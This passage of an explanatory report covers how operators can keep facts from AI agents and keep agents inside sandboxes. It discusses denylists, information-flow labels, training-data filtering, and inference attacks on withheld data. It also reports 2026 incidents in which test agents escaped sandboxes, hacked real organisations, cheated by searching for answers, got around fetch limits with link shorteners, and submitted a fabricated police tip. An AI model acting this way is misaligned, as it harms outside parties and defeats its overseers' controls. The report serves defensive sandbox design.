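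A classifier works better when it can compare content with the restricted text. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes FlowSeal, a system that checks an agent's outgoing messages for private information. An ordinary content classifier receives only the message, but FlowSeal's checker also receives the protected records that may have influenced the message, so it can detect a paraphrase or a coded reference. An evaluator could similarly compare incoming pages with the answer key. But an operator worried about dangerous biology can supply only the procedures it already knows about.

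Costa and colleagues note that a system could use a classifier to relabel an untrusted document as trusted, but they warn that relying on one can weaken the guarantees. Even if the code enforces the labels perfectly, the system is only as reliable as the classifier that assigned them.

### Where labels work

Labels are most useful inside an organisation that owns its data and runs the software that copies it. Much of the information needed to assign labels already exists there. FlowSeal, for example, can take its labels from a system's existing access permissions. Costa and colleagues infer who may read an email from its sender and recipients, although they acknowledge that someone may have shared the email more widely.

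Suppose a company has one agent that prepares the payroll and another that schedules meetings. The company puts the salary folder on the scheduling agent's denylist. The payroll agent then writes a note in a shared folder saying that the budget is tight because of one manager's pay, and gives the figure. The scheduling agent can read the note because the denylist doesn't cover it. With information-flow control, the company's software would give the note the salary file's label when the payroll agent wrote it. The software would then block the scheduling agent from opening the note, without the company having to find it first.

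The company can also limit label creep by labelling small pieces of data. Costa and colleagues label each field of an email separately, so an untrusted message doesn't make the date untrusted. The payroll agent could also start a new session for work that doesn't involve salaries, which would keep the restricted text out of its context.

The protection works only within the company's software. An employee who retypes the salary figure on a personal computer creates an unlabelled copy. If a newspaper publishes the figure, the scheduling agent can find it with a web search.

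Evaluators can use labels on their own computers in the same way. CAISI's agents once read the answer to a hacking task in a configuration file that staff had left in the test environment. If the software that set up the test had labelled the answer and every file containing it, the system could have blocked the agents from opening that file. Labels could also keep an agent from reading transcripts of earlier runs of the same test, but only until someone publishes them on the web.

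## What about facts the model already knows or can work out?

A network filter has no effect on what a model learned in training. That knowledge is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and the agent can use it without sending a request. An agent can also combine information from pages it was allowed to read to work out a fact that appears on none of them.

### Answers from memory

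*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) measured how much search agents know before they search. With every tool removed, the model MiniMax M2.5 still answered 44.5% of the questions in BrowseComp, which are supposed to take long searches. Across 24 model-benchmark pairs, these closed-book scores ran from 20.4% to 62.0%, with the highest on a Chinese-language counterpart of BrowseComp.

Each model had four tries per question and was scored correct if any of them was right, so the scores overstate what a model would get right in a single try. But an agent with four plausible answers and a search tool can check them, which is much easier than searching without any candidate answers.

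The researchers then wrote 335 questions that each depend on a fact published in the previous 90 days. They took the facts from six regularly updated databases on subjects such as films, earthquakes and software flaws. They left out widely reported events, because developers can add prominent news to a model within days. Reviewers also dropped any question that someone could answer from older pages.

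Without tools, every model scored below 2% on these questions. With search, 11 models scored between 28% and 43%, compared with 51% to 77% on BrowseComp. People who tried both sets solved similar shares, 31% and 30%, so the new questions don't seem to be harder to research. The models probably scored lower because their memory no longer helped them.

*EvoBrowseComp* (2026) reports a similar result for 800 questions about recent facts. Models scored below 50% with web tools and below 11% without them. A model trained later in the year may have learned these facts, so *EvoBrowseComp* uses an automated process to replace old questions.

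### Judging a filter by the agent's answers

If an evaluator blocks the pages that answer a set of questions and the agent still gets 40% right, the filter may have let some answers through, or the model may have already known them. Another experiment in *LiveBrowseComp* shows why subtracting the model's closed-book score can fail to correct for what it already knew.

The researchers used BrowseComp-Plus, the frozen corpus described earlier, and removed every document that supported a correct answer. The search tool still worked, so the agents were in the same position as if a perfect filter had blocked those documents.

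| Model | Correct with no tools | Correct with search, supporting documents removed |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| Average of all six models tested | 26.1% | 6.2% |

Every model did worse with search than without it. More than half of the agents' queries started from the model's own guesses, and agents that found no support for a correct guess often moved on to a wrong answer. The effect may be weaker on the live web, because many of the remaining documents were included specifically to look relevant.

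An evaluator who saw only the 6.2% might conclude that the agents didn't know the answers. Subtracting the closed-book score from it gives a leak rate of minus 20 points, which makes no sense. A real leak worth ten points could go unnoticed, because the total would still be well below the closed-book score.

Comparing the runs question by question is safer. If a model fails a question in several closed-book tries and then gets it right with the filter on, the evaluator can read the transcript to see where the answer came from. This is simpler with questions about recent facts. If the model scores below 2% closed-book and the agent scores 15% with the filter on, nearly all of the agent's correct answers must have come from something it retrieved.

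An operator who wants to hide a fact should run the closed-book test before building a filter. If the model can already state the fact, a denylist can only stop it from looking up confirmation.

### Taking the knowledge out of the training data

A developer can try to keep a fact out of a model's weights by removing it from the training text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this with biology relevant to weapons. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same text.

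Their filter began with a list of technical terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on the subject. The filter flagged any training document that contained at least two of the terms. The stricter version deleted every flagged document, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. For a shorter final stage, a milder version passed the flagged documents to a classifier, which cleared nearly half of them.

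O'Brien and colleagues tested what the models had learned with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of fairly harmless knowledge related to biological weapons. The original test was a poor measure of what a model didn't know, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. So they removed questions that other models could guess from the answer choices alone. They also made a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others.

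On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not clearly fall. The filtering also held up under further training on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of the kind of text that had been removed, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood.

But the filtered models could still use the information when it was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and included the relevant abstract with each question. Filtered and unfiltered models both did well. So an agent with a filtered model could probably answer a question from a search snippet that a denylist failed to block.

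Circuit breaking, which trains a model so that harmful text disrupts its internal processing, did stop models from using the abstracts. But no combination of defences worked when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied the abstract. This weakness matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. It is a smaller risk for an operator who keeps control of the weights.

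These were small models that answered single questions and had no tools, so the results are better evidence about recall than about what a capable agent could do.

### Removing a skill

In October 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI tried something similar on a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Before release, it removed security-related material from two later stages of training but kept the general programming tasks. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the company had found that the model's hacking ability was growing as a by-product of broad training.

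Moonshot then gave different models its own test of attacking real software. The agent receives the program, its source code and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code of the agent's choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
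| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but reversed only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. The released model is still very good at hacking.

Moonshot wanted only to ensure that its open weights didn't "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). In Moonshot's own test, K3.1 Pro stayed behind DeepSeek's model, which it would have overtaken without the removal.

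One likely reason this filter did so much less than the one in *Deep Ignorance* is that it was applied later in training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of K3, so the removal probably left in place whatever K3 had already learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the start of training.

The other reason is the kind of knowledge involved. O'Brien and colleagues expect filtering to work best on precise facts found in a small share of the training documents. Breaking into a program draws on general programming ability, which Moonshot wanted to keep, and the test supplies the source code. With both, a model can work out much of the attack without having read about a similar one.

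### How the two filters depend on each other

An agent can get a fact from its training data or by retrieving it, so filtering only one of these routes leaves the other available.

| Fact in the weights? | Copy within reach? | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Answer from memory and check it |
| Yes | No | Answer from memory, if a fruitless search doesn't mislead it |
| No | Yes | Read the answer |
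| No | No | Try to work it out |

If two filters each have an independent 90% chance of keeping a fact out, the chance that both succeed is 81%. Making the retrieval filter perfect would raise that only to 90%, because the model might still remember the fact.

A developer can remove only text that exists at the time of training, so a retrieval filter has to block anything published later. For an old and widely copied fact, a retrieval filter does little unless the developer has already removed the fact from the training data. Most operators use a model that someone else trained, so they can't remove the fact themselves, but they can choose a model that fails the closed-book test.

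A model's ignorance of a subject might also make a leaky denylist work better. Search agents rely heavily on their own guesses about what to look for, and their scores dropped when the questions were about things they hadn't learned. A model with no background in a subject may not recognize which obscure page is worth opening. The tests in *Deep Ignorance* can't confirm this, because the researchers gave the models the right passage instead of making them search for it.

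O'Brien and colleagues suggest combining the two filters. A developer could leave hazardous knowledge out of the weights and store it in a database that the model can search only when working for a trusted user. A vaccine researcher's agent could then read material that a stranger's agent couldn't. The arrangement protects only information that the stranger's agent can't find on the open web.

### Working out a withheld number

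Even with both filters, an agent may be able to deduce the fact. Goguen and Meseguer left this problem out of their definition of noninterference, but researchers had already studied it in statistical databases, which hold private records and release only counts, totals and averages. According to InformIT's *Computer Security and Statistical Databases*, the administrator has to prevent or detect attempts to learn about one person through a series of permitted queries.

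*The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz) showed that refusing any query that covers too few people almost never works as a safeguard, because a user can get the same information from queries about larger groups.

Suppose a clinic's database blocks any salary total that covers fewer than three of its 20 employees. It also blocks totals that cover more than 17, since subtracting one of those from the whole payroll would reveal the total for a small group. Maria is the only female doctor, and someone wants to know her salary.

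| Query | People covered | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Total salary of female doctors | 1 | Refused |
| Total salary of all doctors | 6 | $1,200,000 |
| Total salary of male doctors | 5 | $985,000 |

The difference between the two permitted totals is $215,000, which is Maria's salary. The group "male doctors" is the tracker, which lets the user recover the refused value from two queries that the rule allows.

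A general tracker doesn't have to be chosen with Maria in mind. Let C be the group the database refuses to describe, and let T be any group of middling size, such as everyone hired before 2015. Then

total(C) = total(C or T) + total(C or not T) − total(T) − total(not T)

The first two totals together count every employee once and the members of C a second time. Subtracting the last two removes everyone once, so only C's total is left. Suppose the nine clinic employees hired before 2015 earn $900,000 in all, and the other 11, including Maria, earn $1,000,000. The first two totals are then $1,115,000 and $1,000,000, and the formula again gives $215,000. None of the four queries covers fewer than nine people.

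An agent can do the same with web pages. If a company's annual report gives total sales, and its press releases give sales for every division except one, the agent can work out the missing figure by subtraction even if the page about that division is blocked. Each permitted page is harmless on its own, and the denylist doesn't apply to arithmetic done in the model or its code tool.

A database administrator can add small random errors to the replies, or record each user's queries and refuse any that, combined with earlier ones, would reveal a protected fact. An agent's operator can keep the same kind of record, but can't alter the figures in other people's publications. The operator would also have to know which combinations reveal the fact.

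### Piecing together hints from training

The clinic's user knows which totals to request. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could infer a withheld fact from hints scattered through its training data, without anyone asking it to look for one.

In one experiment, researchers gave GPT-3.5 further training on distances and directions between known cities and places with names such as "City 50337". City 50337 was Paris, but no training document said so. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres from it, so the model couldn't just pick a near neighbour. After training, the model could often name the city, its country or a common food there, at a rate above chance. It did this without writing out any reasoning and without the distances in its prompt.

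In other tasks, models worked out a coin's bias from individual flips and a mathematical function from examples of its inputs and outputs. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task that Treutlein and colleagues gave to both. But the models did this unreliably, and they never learned some of the functions.

The experiments made the inference unusually easy in one respect, because the model saw about 5,000 examples for each unknown place, all pointing to the same answer. Leftover hints about a removed laboratory procedure would be much sparser and mixed with everything else in the training data.

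Later work has extended the result to other kinds of inference. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models can use facts from earlier training to explain examples they meet later. It also describes 2025 work by Betley and colleagues in which models trained to behave in a certain way could describe that behaviour.

*Deep Ignorance* offers some evidence against this. Its filtered models kept their general knowledge of biology but did no better than chance on the stricter version of the test, so they evidently hadn't reconstructed the missing facts from what remained. But these models were small, and the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 suggests that a more capable model might reconstruct them. An agent can also reason in writing, run calculations and look up missing facts, none of which these models could do.

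How well an operator can withhold a fact depends partly on the kind of fact. Nobody can deduce a randomly generated password from the rest of the web, so the operator only has to keep copies of it out of the agent's reach. A chemical reaction follows from textbook principles, and hiding those principles would leave the agent unable to do chemistry.

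## What should a sandbox for a capable agent rely on?

A sandbox limits what an agent can do as well as what it can find out. In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers during tests. By late October, Anthropic had ended live internet access in its internal evaluations, and OpenAI had ended it in the training of its most advanced models. Most of the incidents had little to do with lists of websites, so they can help show what else a sandbox needs.

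### What went wrong in 2026

In July, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test got past the controls meant to keep them offline and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the dataset-sharing site. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a main cause was that agents were trying to cheat by looking up solutions online.

Anthropic then searched its own records and found four hacking tests in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four incidents. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other incidents as severe. Many of those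 transcripts came from work unrelated to hacking, so four in 481 million isn't the failure rate for hacking tests with an open connection.

An unnamed source gave a slightly different explanation in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), which also covers a similar OpenAI incident. The source said the sandboxes had internet access to give evaluators a realistic picture of the models' abilities, but the companies hadn't fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. If so, a misunderstanding rather than a technical slip may have left some of these connections open.

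The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access when testing it. The model, which lacked the safeguards against hacking in Anthropic's general releases, had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. AISI no longer enables internet access by default in such tests.

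*OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (Constantin, 2026) describes another failure. On 20 September, an OpenAI research model got online during a training run because a server was misconfigured. OpenAI paused its most advanced training for 11 days.

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported four groups of milder cases from the company's evaluations and its staff's own use of Claude. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its fetch tool. The form was a police department's page for tips, and Claude had made up the tip, according to Rijo's *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude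 workarounds* (2026). Anthropic says the real-world impact was minimal. It didn't say how many incidents it found or how many transcripts it reviewed, so outsiders can't tell how common the incidents were.

| Incident | Did the testers intend internet access? | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models and Hugging Face | No | Agents exploited software flaws |
| Anthropic's four hacking tests | No, according to Anthropic | Misconfiguration |
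| AISI's test of Mythos 5 | Yes | The model went beyond the test's scope |
| OpenAI's September training run | No | Misconfiguration |
| Anthropic's milder cases | At least sometimes | Claude got around restrictions or misused live websites |

A longer denylist would have done little about the misconfigurations or the software flaws. A misconfigured network can let an agent out by a route the denylist doesn't check, and an agent that exploits a flaw may get past the check.

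In AISI's test, the whole internet was open, so anyone writing a useful denylist would have had to predict which strangers' systems the model might attack. That is hard to predict. In one of Anthropic's four incidents, the test's fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, which nobody would have thought to put on a denylist. Even an allowlist might have failed if it had permitted the target by name and the agent's computer had looked the name up on the real internet.

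The link-shortening cases are the closest to a denylist failure. A short link gives a page another address, as a mirror or relay does, so a rule that checks only the requested address may not match. The limits Claude got around may not have been a denylist, but a denylist could have the same weakness.

### Moving off the live web

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. In August the company set new rules for outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards, and it follows the same rules internally. Hacking tests now run offline by default, except for a connection to the model itself. Testers must confirm this before every evaluation.

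Testers should have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox before the real test begins. The model first examines the configuration, then tries to escape under close human supervision and without internet access. Testers instruct it to stop and report if it succeeds. During the test, a monitor given the permitted scope follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends the run if the model goes outside that scope.

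Testers should also check that each task is solvable, which gives the agent less reason to leave the sandbox. Agents often look for another way to finish a task that they can't complete as intended. OpenAI has evidence of this from the Hugging Face incident. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks before the incident, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during it.

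Testers should also tell a model not to access the internet, instead of telling it that it has no access. A model that believes it has no access may mistake a real website for part of the simulation. Anthropic suspects that this contributed to its incidents, although it also blames the models for explaining away evidence that the systems were real.

On 9 October, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Rijo writes that access will stay off until the company confirms that its new monitoring tools reliably catch the behaviour it reported. The tools blocked every case in the report, but that's a fairly easy test, since Anthropic already knew about those cases. Their performance on behaviour nobody has seen before matters more.

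OpenAI announced on 23 October that its most advanced models now browse and search a stored copy of the web during training. To test this setup, OpenAI had teams of its strongest models try to get online, cross internal security boundaries and pass messages between isolated tasks. Constantin reports that some agents combined several bugs to escape the small virtual machines used as sandboxes. Others signalled between separate machines through the timing of shared hardware, a modern version of the covert channel that Lampson described in 1973.

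As a result, OpenAI fixed flaws in several widely used open-source programs and added monitoring for the hidden signals. It said the agents had found no easy way out of the sandbox that its monitors would miss. It still expects future models to find flaws it doesn't know about.

Both companies therefore want more than one barrier between an agent and the internet. Anthropic has set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes network controls designed so that one compromised program doesn't by itself give access to the internet or another internal network. If two barriers each have an independent 1% chance of failing, both fail once in 10,000 times. The benefit is much smaller if one bug or careless setting can defeat both.

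An agent searching a stored copy of the web can still find any fact that nobody has removed from it. But it can't send a police department a false tip, because a stored page isn't connected to the department. Moving an agent offline therefore mainly protects other people's systems from the agent.

### The case against isolation

Isolation is expensive and slows research. OpenAI says its stricter standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". By mid-August, it had paused one kind of training on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. Many tests and training jobs for its coming Astra model were waiting to move to more secure environments. OpenAI moved safety work first because the delays affected that too.

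Monitoring agents adds to the cost of running them. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity being checked. At that rate, if running a set of agents costs $1 million, monitoring them costs about another $200,000.

Complete isolation also isn't practical yet. Constantin notes that a test needs some outside connections to run and to let people watch it. Each connection is a possible way out, so most of the work of building a sandbox is finding and securing every service the agent depends on.

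A more basic objection is that people want agents for jobs that require the internet. An agent with no connection can't book a train or check whether a shop has something in stock. Offline tests may also be a poor guide to how it will behave online. AISI's test revealed what Mythos 5 would do on the live internet partly because the model could reach it. In an offline test, the same attempts would have failed harmlessly, but testers might have found it harder to tell whether the model understood that its targets were real.

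These are good reasons not to make isolation permanent or universal, and neither company has done so. OpenAI says training will stay offline until better safeguards exist. Anthropic allows for outside tests that need the internet, and says it will work with the testers to learn whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope.

The objections are weaker for models still in development. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out that such models may not have finished their safety training. The company's main safeguard accordingly changes over a model's life. *Managing frontier AI risk* prioritizes sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff start to use a model, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release. A developer can therefore keep a model offline during training even if it plans to sell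 an agent with internet access.

Monitoring speed matters a great deal once an agent is online. In August, OpenAI aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flagged a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff then had 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they were expected to pause the activity. An agent could take hundreds of actions in that hour. Anthropic's classifier for its own hacking tests checks each action before it runs, so it can block the first harmful step if it detects that step. A slower review can still limit the damage and help developers fix the cause, but it can't take back a form the agent has submitted.

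### Matching the control to the purpose

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier training run before they continue it, ideally with a safety case, which is a structured argument about risk backed by evidence, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. An operator could do this on a small scale by writing down what each control in a sandbox is for, because a denylist suits some purposes much better than others.

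| Purpose | What should do most of the work | What a denylist adds |
|---|---|---|
| Hide test answers | A frozen corpus searched for the questions' wording, or live search with a review of every transcript | Blocks known copies cheaply |
| Keep out hazardous knowledge | A model that fails the closed-book test, and a frozen corpus checked for the material | Very little |
| Respect sites' refusals | A denylist in every tool, including search | It is the main control |
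| Avoid malicious pages | Limits on what the agent may do after it reads untrusted text | Blocks known malicious sites before they load |
| Prevent harmful actions on live sites | No live connection, or a short allowlist and a monitor that can stop an action before it runs | Blocks some known dangerous destinations, such as anonymous upload sites |

A denylist works best when a site refuses automated visits, because the owner objects to visits to a particular address and a list entry can block them. In Saxton's tests, Claude Code refused to open pages from Reddit, *The Economist* and *The Verge* before sending them any request. Its search tool also rejected *The Guardian* as a site to search. This spares these publishers some automated visits, though it may not keep their reporting out of AI products.

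A denylist is a sensible first step for protecting test answers, because it leaves reviewers fewer leaks to find in the transcripts and correct.

An operator worried about a dangerous procedure has no such remedy, so a list that blocks most copies may be no better than no list. It could do harm if the operator trusts it enough to skip the closed-book test or give the agent a wider choice of sources. The list is still worth having to prevent accidental contact.

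A denylist gives partial protection against malicious pages. Blocking a known malicious site stops it from hijacking the agent, but attackers can put hostile instructions on a new site or in a comment on a respectable one. The operator should therefore assume that the agent will read some hostile text, and should limit what it can do afterward. FIDES, the information-flow system described earlier, takes this approach.

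Ranum's argument for listing what to permit is strong for harmful actions, because an agent could do damage on almost any website that accepts form submissions but usually needs to act on only a few. The operator could let it read stored copies of pages from the rest of the web, so that it stays useful for much of its research but can't change anything there.

Many agents need several of these controls at once. Suppose a company wants an agent to research suppliers and then place an order. The agent could do the research in a stored copy of the web, with a denylist for publishers that have refused access, and connect live only to the supplier the company has approved. A person could check the order before the agent sends it. A hostile page might still distort the agent's recommendation, but it couldn't make the agent pay anyone the company hasn't approved.

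### Measuring what a filter stops

An operator can measure how much a filter restricts an agent's answers by giving the same model the same questions three times: closed-book, with unrestricted web access (the open score) and with the filter on (the filtered score). Then

share of the gain that remains = (filtered score − closed-book score) / (open score − closed-book score)

In an invented example, an agent scores 30% closed-book, 80% with open access and 65% with the filter. Open access adds 50 percentage points and filtered access adds 35, so the agent keeps 35/50, or 70%, of the gain from open access despite the filter.

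The filtered score of 65% would be misleading on its own, because the model could have answered almost half that many questions without any sources. The fall from 80% to 65% is also hard to interpret without the closed-book score. If the model had scored 60% closed-book, the same fall would mean the filter had removed three-quarters of the gain from having sources.

The operator should repeat the measurement with harmless questions that the agent should be able to research. A good filter leaves a share near 0% for the forbidden questions and near 100% for the harmless ones. A low share on the forbidden questions isn't enough to show that a filter is good, because cutting off all outside sources gives 0% for both sets.

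The formula needs a large gap between the open-book and closed-book scores. On the 100 medical questions described earlier, search raised Gemini Deep Research's score by only two points, so a single question would change the result by 50 percentage points. Chance matters even when the gap is large. In the invented example, if each score came from a separate set of 200 questions, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 54% to 86%. Using the same questions in all three runs usually narrows the interval.

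The result can also be negative, because a model that searches without success may abandon answers it already knew. This happened when researchers removed the supporting documents from a frozen corpus. Using only questions that the model consistently gets wrong without search avoids most of this problem.

Not everything that remains is a leak, because an agent may answer a test question through the honest research that the evaluator wants to measure. To isolate leaks, the operator can ask about canary tokens instead of real facts. The closed-book score should then be about zero, so the formula reduces to the filtered score divided by the open score.

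An average is the wrong measure to rely on for hazardous knowledge. If an agent could find all 100 forbidden procedures with open access and none closed-book, a sandbox that left 2% of that gain would still let it find two. Even if 100 independent runs produce no leak, the true rate could be as high as 3% per run, at 95% confidence. At that rate, another 100 runs would produce at least one leak about 95% of the time.
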